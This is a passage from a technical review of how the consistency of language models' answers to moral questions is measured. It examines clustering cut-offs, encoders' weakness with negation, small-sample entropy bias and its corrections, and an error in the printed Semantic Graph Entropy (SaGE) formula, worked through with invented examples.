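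Hoche and colleagues also found this problem in answers to questions. They had a language model change only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example replacing Darwin with Wallace. An ordinary sentence encoder gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, but only 0.36 to pairs that gave the same answer, once as a full sentence and once as just the name. No single cut-off can separate the typical contradiction, which requires a value above 0.91, and also join the typical matching pair, which requires one below 0.36. Similarly, the moral answer "Tell her." might not be grouped with a three-paragraph case for telling her.

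All of these tests use pairs with nearly the same wording or very different lengths. People who disagree about a moral question usually give different reasons, so their answers should be easier to tell apart than a sentence and its negation. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested a closer case. They gave encoders a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it, then counted how many of the retrieved arguments took the wrong side. On one test set, the rate was 33.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent encoder, and 41.1% for Instructor-XL. Paired arguments in their data shared only about 9% of their words on average, so near-identical wording can't explain all of the errors. The encoders matched an instruction with an argument rather than comparing two answers, so the rates may not carry over exactly.

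Training reduces the problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an early encoder retrained on negated sentences. Sparacino and colleagues trained encoders on arguments from both sides of the same claim, and the rate at which Qwen retrieved wrong-side arguments fell from 33.5% to 3.9%. But it then retrieved more arguments that had the right stance on the wrong claim. This would probably matter less for a consistency score, since all the answers in a set respond to the same question.

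Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the entries of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder test with three candidates, including negated antonyms, 200 training examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74%. That is a large gain for so little data, but the encoders are still wrong about a quarter of the time on average, so they remain poor at distinguishing stances.

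### How a looser cut-off moves the score

Suppose a looser cut-off merges two clusters with shares p and q and leaves the others alone. The entropy falls by

p ln((p + q)/p) + q ln((p + q)/q).

Both fractions are at least 1, so neither logarithm is negative and the entropy can't rise. In the earlier example of ten answers, merging the five that say "tell" with the three that say "tell only if certain" lowers the entropy from about 1.030 to 0.500 nats.

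The argument applies to any change of cut-off as long as the clusters are nested, meaning that each cluster at the looser cut-off consists of whole clusters from the stricter one. Connected components are nested because lowering the cut-off adds links and never removes any. Average linkage also gives nested clusters, since a looser cut-off continues the same series of merges. With either method, loosening the cut-off can only raise the consistency score or leave it unchanged. A developer can therefore raise the score without changing the model.

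Greedy clustering, which places the answers one at a time as the two-way entailment procedure does, does not guarantee this. For example, four answers might be placed in the order A, B, C, D, where B is a plain "tell her" and the others each add a different detail. B has a similarity of 0.78 to A and 0.85 to both C and D, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.60.

- At a cut-off of 0.80, B doesn't match A and starts its own cluster, which C and D then join. The clusters are {A} and {B, C, D}, and the score is 0.59.
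- At a cut-off of 0.75, B joins A. C and D match B, but the program compares them only with A, so each starts a new cluster. The clusters are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and the score is 0.25.

The looser cut-off lowers the score here only because B no longer leads a cluster. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe average linkage in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix is greedy, adding each answer to the first cluster whose members are close enough on average. The two methods could produce different clusters from the same answers, and of the two, only average linkage guarantees that the scores rise steadily. K-medoids doesn't guarantee this either, because its three clusters need not come from splitting one of its two clusters.

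### How the ranking of two models can reverse

Even with nested clusters, changing the cut-off can affect one model much more than another. Suppose models A and B each give six answers to the infidelity question. Three of A's answers say to tell the friend and three say to stay out of it, and the two groups are worded differently enough that both cut-offs separate them. B's answers form three pairs at the strict cut-off and a single cluster at the loose one.

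| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3: 0.693 nats, score 0.61 | 3, 3: 0.693 nats, score 0.61 |
| Model B | 2, 2, 2: 1.099 nats, score 0.39 | 6: 0 nats, score 1 |

Model A is more consistent at the strict cut-off and model B at the loose one. The entropies don't show which result is right, so someone has to read the answers. B's answers might all say to tell her, with two citing honesty, two her health and two her right to decide. The loose cut-off is then correct for anyone who wants to compare verdicts. But B's three pairs might say "tell her", "don't tell her" and "tell her if you are certain", in such similar words that the loose cut-off merges them. In that case B changes its advice more than A does and still gets a perfect score.

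### Cut-offs in use

Researchers have used quite different cut-offs and chosen them in different ways. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, grouped answers to factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.75, which they chose using an internal evaluation by native speakers. It is the only cut-off in the table below based on people's judgment of the answers.

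A program that groups answers using an entailment model's probabilities also needs a cut-off. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses entropy to decide when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one, and groups two answers when the probability of entailment exceeds 0.5 in both directions. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) requires a probability of at least 0.5 in its detector of fabricated answers. Neither paper explains its choice where it defines the rule. Above 0.5, entailment is more probable than "neutral" and "contradiction" combined, but that doesn't make 0.5 the best cut-off for any particular kind of text.

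| Source | Cut-off for grouping answers | How the authors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Cosine similarity 0.75 | Evaluation by native speakers |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Cosine similarity 0.95 | Best AUROC among five values |
| Hoche and colleagues | Similarity 0.5, with their own trained encoder | Fixed in advance, without tuning |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Average distance to the medoid of at most 0.10 to 0.25 | Tuned for AUROC, by model and question set |
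| Pishehvar and colleagues | Entailment probability above 0.5, both ways | No reason given with the definition |
| Bera and colleagues | Entailment probability of at least 0.5, both ways | No reason given with the definition |

The cosine cut-offs in the table aren't comparable, because similarity scores fall in different ranges for different encoders. For sentence pairs that people rated as very dissimilar, Cao found similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 with most encoders, but between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family. A cut-off of 0.75 that works with LaBSE could therefore group unrelated sentences together when used with E5.

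Two of these groups also varied the cut-off. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 0.95 on four sets of factual questions, and AUROC improved as the cut-off became stricter. On trivia, AUROC fell again above 0.95. But they used the same encoder for clustering and for labelling correctness, marking an answer as correct when its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95. The encoder's errors in judging similarity therefore affect the labels as well as the clusters, and the apparent optimum at 0.95 may partly reflect the labelling rule.

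Hoche and colleagues used a separate language model to mark answers, so their test doesn't have this problem. The AUROC of discrete semantic entropy with their encoder rose steadily from 0.656 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the strictest value they tried. They kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing the best value on the test data would have inflated the method's score.

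We found no comparable test on moral or opinion answers. The factual results probably don't transfer. A strict cut-off helps when a single wrong name makes an answer false, but moral answers with the same verdict can differ in most of their content. AUROC is also the wrong target, because it depends only on the order of the entropies, while a consistency score of 0.4 or 0.9 is meant to be read as a level. A cut-off that splits every set of answers too finely can still have a good AUROC, yet it could make the scores badly wrong.

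### Choosing a cut-off for moral answers

The simplest precaution is to report the score as a curve over many cut-offs. This takes little extra computing because the similarities stay the same. With average linkage or connected components, six answers can merge at most five times, so the score changes at no more than five cut-offs. The program can find each of these exactly. If one model's curve lies above another's over the whole plausible range, the ranking doesn't depend on the cut-off. If the curves cross, as they do for models A and B, the evaluator should report where.

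A curve can't show which cut-offs are plausible, so the evaluator also needs pairs of answers to the same kind of moral question, preferably from the models under test, labelled by people who have read them. The labellers need a written rule for what counts as the same stance, including how to treat conditional advice. The evaluator then counts two kinds of error at each cut-off: same-stance pairs that it separates and different-stance pairs that it joins. It is safer to choose the cut-off on some questions and measure the errors on others, since answers to one question tend to resemble each other. The evaluator needs to choose a new cut-off after changing the encoder or starting to encode the question along with the answer.

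The sample should include difficult pairs, such as two answers that give opposite verdicts in similar words, or a one-line answer and a long one that give the same verdict. Natural examples of the first kind may be scarce. Sparacino and colleagues had a language model rewrite arguments so that they no longer supported the same side while keeping much of the wording. The rewritten pairs shared 59% of their words. A similar method could supply test pairs for moral advice, but people would still need to check the labels.

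A small error rate on pairs can cause large errors in clusters. Suppose five answers are "tell her" and five are "stay out of it", and the cut-off wrongly links 5% of opposing pairs. There are 25 such pairs, and with connected components a single false link merges the two groups. If the errors were independent, this would happen in 72% of cases. Average linkage is less sensitive to such errors because it averages similarity over all 25 pairs, so one high value has little effect. The evaluator should therefore compare whole clusters with the labels, as well as pairs.

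If the similarities of same-stance and opposite-stance pairs overlap heavily, no cut-off will separate them well, and the evaluator needs a different encoder or a different way of comparing answers. Graph scores that use the similarities directly don't need a cut-off, but they would still count "tell her" and "don't tell her" as similar if the encoder gives them similar embeddings.

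## How well automatic clusters match human ones, and what few samples do to the score

Evaluators still have to compare their clusters with groups made by people, whichever rule and cut-off they choose. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues did this for factual questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (September 2025). They also measured how much lower the entropy of ten answers is than the entropy of a hundred.

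### The human groups

Their data set, POTATO ("Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries"), has 131 questions with more than one correct answer. One asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. For some questions, that person put all 100 answers into a single group, even though other answers would also have been correct.

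McCabe, Melamed and colleagues compared these groups with the output of several programs. Some used two-way entailment, with either GPT-4o-mini or a small DeBERTa model as the classifier, and they ran DeBERTa both with and without the question attached. The others used vectors from the encoder bge-base, clustered by DBSCAN at four radii from 0.05 to 0.15 or by HDBSCAN, a variant that doesn't need a fixed radius. They scored the match in three ways:

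- The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the program's joined pairs that the person also joined, and the share of the person's joined pairs that the program also joined.
- Normalised mutual information measures, from 0 to 1, how much an answer's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs on which the program and the person agree, whether they join the pair or separate it.

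These can give quite different results for the same clusters. For example, a person sorts the ten invented answers to the infidelity question into five "tell", three "tell only if certain" and two "stay out of it". The table shows the results four possible programs would get.

| Program's clusters | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairwise agreement | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
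| Same as the person's (5, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| "Tell" split by reason (3, 2, 3, 2) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| "Tell" merged with "tell only if certain" (8, 2) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Every answer alone | 0 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0 |

Pairwise agreement is slightly higher for the useless last grouping than for the merged one. When a set of answers contains several meanings, most pairs differ, so a program that never groups answers together is right about most pairs.

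Questions whose answers all have the same meaning need separate treatment. If the person puts all 100 answers in one group and the program puts one of them in a separate group, pairwise agreement is 0.98 and the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which here is just its square root, is 0.99. Normalised mutual information is 0 because the person's grouping has zero entropy, yet the consistency score would fall only slightly, from 1 to 0.99.

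McCabe, Melamed and colleagues computed the measures separately for questions with one meaning and questions with several. In both cases, a version of two-way entailment matched the human annotator best on most measures. DeBERTa, when not shown the question, did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it from then on. A small classifier is probably good enough for short factual answers. But only one person grouped the answers, so the comparison can't show how often two people would group them differently.

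None of these questions is about morality, and the programs could easily rank differently on moral answers. Strict entailment would separate answers that give different reasons, while embeddings could merge answers that give opposite advice. In Cao's polar bear example, bge-base put a sentence at a distance of only 0.04 from its negation, which is within even the smallest DBSCAN radius in the comparison.

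Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on moral or opinion answers. One likely reason is that most work judges uncertainty scores by how well they predict correctness, as Liang and colleagues observe. The closest is a check on medical advice in *Calibrated?* (2026), where GPT-5-mini grouped answers that recommended the same drug, diagnosis or treatment, regardless of how much explanation each gave. That is close to grouping moral answers by verdict. The researchers read 50 random clusters to confirm that the answers inside each were similar. This can catch over-merging but not over-splitting, since two clusters that belong together both look fine when read alone. They did no larger check, partly because they consider clustering "inherently underdetermined", with several valid groupings for the same answers. Even so, an evaluator reporting a consistency score has to pick one of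 those groupings and test the program against it.

### Why few answers make a model look too consistent

Even perfect clusters give the wrong entropy if there are too few answers. Suppose a model says "tell her" 80% of the time and "stay out of it" 20% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.500 nats. With five answers, three things can happen:

- All five agree, in 32.8% of runs. The entropy is 0.
- They split four to one, in 41.6% of runs. The entropy is 0.500.
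- They split three to two, in 25.6% of runs. The entropy is 0.673.

The average is 0.380, about a quarter too low. In a third of runs the evaluator sees a perfectly consistent model.

The observed shares are right on average, but their entropy is too low on average because entropy is a concave function of the shares. Runs with too few minority answers lower it by more than runs with too many raise it. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the average shortfall, which is (r − 1)/2n nats for r categories and a large number n of answers. Here that comes to 0.10, slightly less than the actual 0.12. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues found that the probability-weighted version of semantic entropy fell short by about as much as the version based on counts.

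The number of answers also affects the consistency score through the divisor. The next table shows results for the same 80/20 model as the sample grows, with entropy divided once by the logarithm of the number of answers and once by ln 4, for four fixed stances.

| Answers | Runs in which all agree | Average entropy | Average score, divisor ln n | Average score, divisor ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
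| 5 | 33% | 0.380 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.443 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.474 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 100 | almost none | 0.495 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

As the sample size n grows, the score with the fixed divisor falls towards its true value of 0.64. The score with ln n keeps rising, although the model never changes, because ln n grows faster than the entropy. Scores normalised by ln n are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size.

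The bias can also make Scherrer and colleagues' measure (pooled entropy minus the average within each wording) show an effect of wording where there is none. If the 80/20 model gives five answers to each of two wordings, and the wording has no effect on its answers, the entropy averages 0.443 nats for the pooled ten and 0.380 for each set of five. The difference is 0.063 nats of apparent inconsistency, all of it due to the sample sizes.

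### Correcting for stances that never came up

Most of the corrections come from ecology, where researchers have the same problem when they estimate species diversity from a small catch. The Good–Turing method uses singletons, which are clusters with exactly one answer. If n answers include f₁ singletons, it estimates that the observed clusters cover a share C = 1 − f₁/n of the answers the model would give. Dividing the observed number of clusters by C gives an estimate of the total, including unseen ones.

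The Chao–Shen estimator uses C to correct the entropy:

H = −Σ C p_k ln(C p_k) / (1 − (1 − C p_k)ⁿ).

Multiplying each share p_k by C reserves some probability for unseen clusters. The denominator is the estimated probability that a cluster appears at least once in n answers. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare clusters that appeared, to compensate for those that didn't.

For the 80/20 model with five answers, this correction raises the average estimate from 0.380 to 0.510, very close to the true value of 0.500. But none of the individual estimates is close to 0.500. They are 0 when all five answers agree, 0.79 for a four-to-one split and 0.71 for three to two. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The correction is probably still worth using for a model's average over hundreds of questions, because averaging largely cancels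 random errors but not bias. For a single question, it can make the estimate worse.

Good–Turing also adds nothing when there are no singletons, and it fails when every answer is a singleton, because C is then 0. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues handle both cases with a second estimate of the number of clusters, based on a graph whose links are weighted by entailment probabilities. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two, or the graph's alone when every answer is a singleton. They use this hybrid in place of Good–Turing in the entropy formula.

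They tested the estimators on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions, including POTATO. Since nobody knows a model's true entropy, they compared each estimate from ten answers with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers. The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The mean squared error, averaged over these combinations, was 1.04 without correction, 0.70 with Chao–Shen and 0.51 with the hybrid. The hybrid roughly halved the error, but the square root of 0.51 is about 0.7, which is large when four equally common stances have an entropy of 1.39. But these factual questions can have far more than four answers, so the errors for moral stances should be smaller.

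The correction sometimes overestimates the entropy. For three POTATO questions, one model gave an answer with a second meaning so rarely that the entropy of its 100 answers was below 0.05. The rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers, so the hybrid estimate was about ten times too high.

The best correction depends on the number of categories. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) simulated samples of ten from 72 known distributions and compared eight estimators. Its own method estimates the unseen share by finding a value that, if correct, is about the share a sample of this size would be expected to miss. The ranges below give the root-mean-square error in nats across eight shapes of distribution.

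| Estimator | 2 to 10 categories | 20 to 50 categories |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.81 to 1.39 |
| James–Stein | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.67 to 1.35 |
| SENECA | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.60 |

The James–Stein estimator pulls the observed shares towards equal shares. McCabe and Huang suggest it when the evaluator knows in advance that there are few categories, as with four fixed stances. The remaining error of roughly 0.3 nats would move a score divided by ln 4 by about 0.2, so ten answers to one question give only a rough score. Grouping answers by reason could produce dozens of clusters, and SENECA is clearly better in that case.

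Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, estimate entropy from the list of cluster sizes alone, ignoring which cluster is which. Their program finds the set of probabilities, including those of unseen clusters, that makes this list most likely, and computes the entropy from it. With an extra correction for common categories, the number of samples needed for an error of ε with k categories is proportional to k/(ε ln k), which is the best possible rate when k is large. Their simulations start at 100 samples, and one of their real examples is the vocabulary of *Moby Dick*, with 16,509 distinct words, which is a very different problem from estimating entropy over four moral stances.

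They also tried the method on ten answers per question from four language models. It had a higher AUROC than uncorrected entropy in nine of 12 combinations of model and question set, but the average gain was only 0.004. This test comes closer to measuring consistency than most, because they labeled each question by whether the embeddings of 50 further answers stayed close to that of the model's low-temperature answer. But AUROC doesn't measure how much closer the method gets to the true entropy with ten answers.

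McCabe, Melamed and colleagues found that each further batch of ten answers added less information about the clusters, and that there was little left to gain well before 100 answers. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines Good–Turing with a different graph measure, reports that its correction helps mostly at the smallest sample sizes.

When all the answers fall in one cluster, Chao–Shen still gives 0, and SENECA gives the same result as no correction. A model that always takes the same stance would produce the same counts. The evaluator can, however, report an upper limit on the combined share of the other stances. At 95% confidence, this limit is 26% if ten answers agree and 45% if five do.

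### When the two errors cancel

Small samples make the entropy estimate too low, while a clustering program that separates equivalent answers makes it too high. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues take the clusters as given and warn that such separation could push the final estimate above the true value. Their comparison of ten answers with 100 can't detect this error, because the same program clusters both samples.

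The two errors can cancel exactly. Suppose all five answers sampled from the 80/20 model are "tell her," and the program puts one of them in a separate cluster because it mentions her health. The clusters then contain four answers and one, which gives the true entropy of 0.500 even though the answer counted as dissent also recommends telling her.

If the program always wrongly separates a tenth of the "tell her" answers from the rest, collecting more answers makes the result less accurate. The average entropy from five answers is 0.54, close to the truth. As the sample grows, the sampling error disappears but the splitting error remains, so the entropy climbs to 0.76. An evaluator who saw only the numbers might conclude that the larger sample had uncovered new stances.

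Correcting for unseen clusters has a similar effect, because over-splitting produces singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate of how much is missing rises with the number of singletons. In the run where all five answers say "tell her", Chao–Shen would raise the estimate from 0.500 to 0.79. It makes sense to check the clusters against human groups before applying any correction, starting with the singletons, which affect it most.

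## Semantic Graph Entropy: what the formula computes

Cluster entropy requires deciding which answers count as the same, but Semantic Graph Entropy does not. It links every pair of answers in a graph, weights each link by how far apart the two answers are, and computes an entropy from the weights. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues introduced it for moral questions, as SGE, in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (January 2024). They published a revised version, called SaGE, a month later in *SaGE* (2024). The two papers print different formulas, and the second formula can't be right as printed.

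### From a question to a graph

The pipeline in *SaGE* has five steps:

1. **Paraphrase the question.** Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of about 38,000 exchanges between people and chatbots, with rules of thumb that people wrote for them. A language model called Vicuna-13B wrote five paraphrases of each question. They kept the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, a measure that rewards keeping the meaning while changing the words.
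2. **Collect answers.** The model under test answers each paraphrase.
3. **Write a rule of thumb for each answer.** Vicuna reads a question with its answer and states the moral principle behind the answer in one sentence.
4. **Build the graph.** A Sentence-BERT encoder, trained on entailment data, turns each rule into a vector. Each vector is a vertex of the graph, and an edge joins every two vertices.
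5. **Compute the entropy** from the weights of the edges, and convert it to a score.

The January version had ten paraphrases per question instead of five. Both papers also report scores for graphs built from the answers themselves, without the third step.

Each wording gets only one answer, so the score can't show whether two answers differ because of the wording or because of random decoding. Scherrer and colleagues could separate these effects because they sampled each wording several times.

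### Graph entropy

Graph entropy measures the structure of a graph, and researchers in chemistry, biology and sociology have used versions of it since the 1950s. In the version that Bonagiri and colleagues adopt, each vertex v_i gets a number f(v_i), and its probability is its share of the total:

p(v_i) = f(v_i) / (f(v_1) + f(v_2) + … + f(v_n)).

The graph entropy H is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. In SGE, f(v_i) is the sum of the edge weights at vertex v_i, which is the total cosine distance from that rule to all the others. A rule that is far from the rest therefore gets a higher probability.

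Unlike the shares in cluster entropy, these probabilities each belong to a single answer, however many others agree with it. An answer's probability is its share of the total distance.

As a result, the entropy alone doesn't measure consistency. If five rules are all 0.01 apart, and so nearly identical, each has a probability of 1/5 and the entropy is ln 5 = 1.609 nats. Both values are the same if the rules are all 0.9 apart. To account for the size of the distances, SGE multiplies the entropy by the average distance between two vertices. *SaGE* gives a similar reason in a footnote, that the entropy captures the structure of the graph and the extra factor captures how similar the sentences are.

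### Two formulas that disagree

With D for the mean distance over all pairs, the January formula is

SGE = 1 − D × H.

The February formula differs from it in several ways.

| | SGE (January 2024) | SaGE (February 2024), as printed |
|---|---|---|
| f(v_i) | Sum of cosine distances | Sum of cosine similarities |
| Scaling factor | Sum of distances / n(n − 1) | Sum of similarities / n(n − 1) |
| Entropy term | −Σ p ln p | Σ p ln p |
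| Divided by ln n | No | Yes |
| Score | 1 − factor × entropy term | 1 − factor × entropy term / ln n |

Identical answers are a simple test for any consistency score. When the formula uses distances, the score sensibly tends to 1 as the answers get closer together, because D shrinks towards 0 while H can't exceed ln n, so their product shrinks to 0. When all the distances are exactly 0, each probability is 0/0, so a program needs a special rule to return 1.

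The printed similarity formula fails this test. For five identical answers, every similarity is 1. The sums include each answer's similarity to itself, so each f(v_i) is 5, each probability is 1/5, and the scaling factor is 25/20 = 1.25. The missing minus sign makes the entropy term −ln 5, so the score is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. Restoring the sign gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Leaving out the self-similarities would make the factor 1, and the score would be 2 without the minus sign or 0 with it.

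The next table adds the case of five unrelated answers, where each pair has a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1.

| Formula | Five identical answers | Five unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| SGE | Tends to 1 | −0.61 |
| SGE, with the entropy divided by ln n | Tends to 1 | 0 |
| SaGE as printed | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| SaGE with the minus sign restored | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The printed version puts identical and unrelated answers in the right order, but its scores can't fall below 1 unless the similarities are negative on average. Restoring the minus sign reverses the order, so unrelated answers look more consistent than identical ones.

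Bonagiri and colleagues published the same equations, with the error, in the LREC-COLING 2024 proceedings, and Bonagiri repeated them in a thesis a year later.

### Which formula produced the scores?

The scores reported in *SaGE* range from 0.146 to 0.681, which the formula as printed cannot produce. Restoring the minus sign could give scores in this range, but less similar answers would score higher. The reported scores are evidently higher for more similar answers, since they broadly rise with BERTScore, a separate measure of text similarity.

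The distance version fits both the range and the direction. *SaGE* defines the graph's edges as cosine distances shortly before the equations switch to similarity, and adds that higher entropy means less consistency. Bonagiri and colleagues also define the distance between two vertices as cosine distance in their conference slides.

Some evidence favours the similarity version. *SaGE* justifies summing similarities on the assumption that similar texts share more information, and the footnote refers to the average similarity, so the switch to similarity isn't a single slip. Code that multiplied mean similarity by normalised entropy would also give scores in the right range and direction. The distance version is therefore an inference from the papers and their scores, and only the code could confirm it.

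The division by ln n is harder to settle. Both papers report answer scores of 0.641 and 0.681 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but with the models swapped. The BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore figures for these answers, which measure overlap in wording or meaning, also match once the models are swapped. This suggests that the numbers in both papers came from one calculation on one set of answers. But only the February formula divides by ln n, so the two formulas can't both describe that calculation. For five answers, a score of 0.681 with the division would be about 0.49 without it.

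The score is better with the division because, without it, the result depends heavily on the number of answers. If every pair of answers is 0.58 apart, five answers score 0.07 and ten score −0.34 without the division, but both sets score 0.42 with it. The ParaScore filter could leave some questions with fewer paraphrases than others, and their scores would then not be comparable without the division.

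### Two camps or general scatter

The calculations below use the distance version divided by ln n. The distances are invented, and neither paper contains these examples.

Suppose a model gives five answers to the infidelity question. Three of the answers are to tell the friend, and two are to stay out of it. Any two answers with the same advice are 0.1 apart, and any two with opposite advice are 0.9 apart.

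- Each answer in the camp of three is 0.1 from two others and 0.9 from two more, a total of 2.0.
- Each answer in the camp of two is 0.1 from one other and 0.9 from three, a total of 2.8.
- The five totals add up to 11.6. Dividing by the 20 ordered pairs gives a mean distance of 0.58.
- The probabilities are 2.0/11.6 = 0.172 for three of the answers and 2.8/11.6 = 0.241 for the other two.
- The entropy is 1.595 nats. Dividing by ln 5 gives 0.991.
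- The score is 1 − 0.58 × 0.991 = 0.425.

Now suppose another model's five answers don't form camps, and every pair is 0.58 apart. The probabilities are equal, the normalised entropy is 1, and the score is 0.42. The two models' scores differ by 0.005, although one model is split between opposite recommendations and the other's answers just vary a good deal. The undivided SGE formula also gives them similar scores, 0.075 and 0.067.

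Even that small difference disappears when the camps are equal in size. With six answers split three and three, each answer has a total distance of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.9. The mean distance is again 0.58, the entropy is at its maximum, and the score is exactly 0.42.

The entropy affects the score more when a single answer differs from the rest. If four answers are identical and the fifth is at a distance of 1 from each of them, each of the four has a total distance of 1 and the outlier has a total distance of 4. The outlier therefore gets half the probability, and the others get an eighth each. The normalised entropy is 0.861, the mean distance is 0.40, and the score is 1 − 0.40 × 0.861 = 0.66.

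The table compares these results with the mean similarity (one minus the mean distance) and with the consistency score from cluster entropy. The clusters use a distance cut-off of 0.3.

| Five answers | Normalised graph entropy | Graph score | Mean similarity | Score from clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camps of three and two | 0.991 | 0.425 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All 0.58 apart | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
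| Four identical, one outlier | 0.861 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| All 0.40 apart | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cluster entropy clearly separates the camps from the scattered answers, but only because the cut-off puts each scattered answer in its own cluster. At a distance cut-off of 0.6, all the scattered answers would join into one cluster and score 1. The graph score doesn't have this instability, because small changes in the distances produce small changes in the score.

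### Why the score stays close to mean similarity

The graph score can be rewritten as the mean similarity plus a bonus:

score = (1 − D) + D × (1 − H / ln n).

The bonus is 0.005 for the camps of three and two and 0.055 for the outlier. It can't get much larger with five answers, because geometry limits how uneven the probabilities can be. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared ordinary distance. The sum of squared distances from one answer to the others is n times its own squared distance from the average vector, plus a part that is the same for every answer. Over all answers, this common part makes up half of the grand total, so each answer gets a probability of at least 1/(2n), which is half of an equal share.

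No answer can have a probability above 1/2 either, because every distance from that answer to another also counts towards the other one. For five answers, the most uneven probabilities within these limits are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their normalised entropy is 0.84, so the bonus is at most about 0.16 times the mean distance. With ten answers, normalised entropy can fall to 0.77, so it can matter somewhat more, but the mean distance still largely determines the score.

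*SaGE* presents the entropy as an advantage over measures that only average pairwise similarity. Testing this would require comparing SaGE with the average cosine similarity from the same encoder, but Bonagiri and colleagues compared it with averages of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. If SaGE agrees better with people than those averages do, the reason could easily be the encoder rather than the entropy.

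A later score does without the entropy. *SeSE* (2025) describes Semantic Graph Density, a measure of uncertainty by Li and colleagues. It is the negative of a weighted average of the pairwise similarities s_ij:

SGD = −Σ s_ij μ(i, j), summed over all pairs.

The weight μ(i, j) combines a weight that is the same for every pair with one that is larger when the model assigned high probabilities to both answers. A setting θ controls the mixture. At θ = 1, all pairs count equally and the score is minus the mean similarity, so both the camps and the scatter score −0.42. Lower values of θ can give the two different scores, but only because of the probabilities the model assigned to the answers.

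The mean similarity over pairs of answers estimates how alike two users' answers would be if each user got a random one. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the answers express two opposed positions or one position loosely. Von Neumann entropy, which uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, distinguishes these cases.

### Doing without a cut-off

A cut-off lets an evaluator ignore small differences in wording, which otherwise all affect the score. Five versions of "tell her" that are each 0.1 apart from the others score 0.90, although their cluster entropy is 0 at any sensible cut-off.

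A score of 1 isn't a realistic target for free-form answers, so the evaluator needs another reference point for a good score. In the January paper, Bonagiri and colleagues computed SGE for the paraphrased questions themselves, which are supposed to mean the same thing, and got 0.860. A model whose answers differed only in wording might score about as high, though answers are usually longer than questions and have more room to vary.

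The score also depends on the encoder. Cao found that some encoders rarely give a similarity below 0.6, even to unrelated sentences. With such an encoder, a model that gave five unrelated answers would still score about 0.6 or more. Scores, like cut-offs, therefore can't be compared across encoders.

The encoder's weakness with negation also directly affects the score. The example of two camps generously assumed that the encoder places opposite advice 0.9 apart. If it puts "tell her" and "don't tell her" only 0.2 apart, and answers within a camp 0.1 apart as before, the model that is split three to two scores 0.84. A second model that always says to tell her, but gives such different reasons that its answers are 0.5 apart, scores 0.50. The model that changes its advice would look much more consistent than the one that doesn't. The formula has no cut-off that an evaluator could adjust to fix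 this.

### The rule of thumb as an intermediate text

The pipeline's third step could reduce this problem by removing differences that don't matter. One answer might say, "Tell her. You'd want to know if it were you, and she trusts you." Another might describe how to arrange a quiet conversation and mention in passing that friends shouldn't keep secrets like this. A rule writer could summarise both as "You should be honest with your friends", and their vertices would then coincide.

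Rules also help with bare answers such as "yes", which mean little without their question. The rule writer's prompt requires a sentence that makes sense out of context and contains both a judgment, such as "you should", and an action. A "yes" to "Should you tell your friend?" and a "no" to "Is it acceptable to keep quiet?" could both become "You should tell a friend whose partner is cheating".

But the rule can also contain things that the answer doesn't. Bonagiri and colleagues' prompt includes worked examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus. In one, the question is "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?", the answer is "It is never worth it," and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." Neither the question nor the answer mentions cowardice, which most people consider a vice, but according to the rule it keeps you out of such fights. The rule also lacks the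 "you should" and the recommended action that the prompt's instructions call for.

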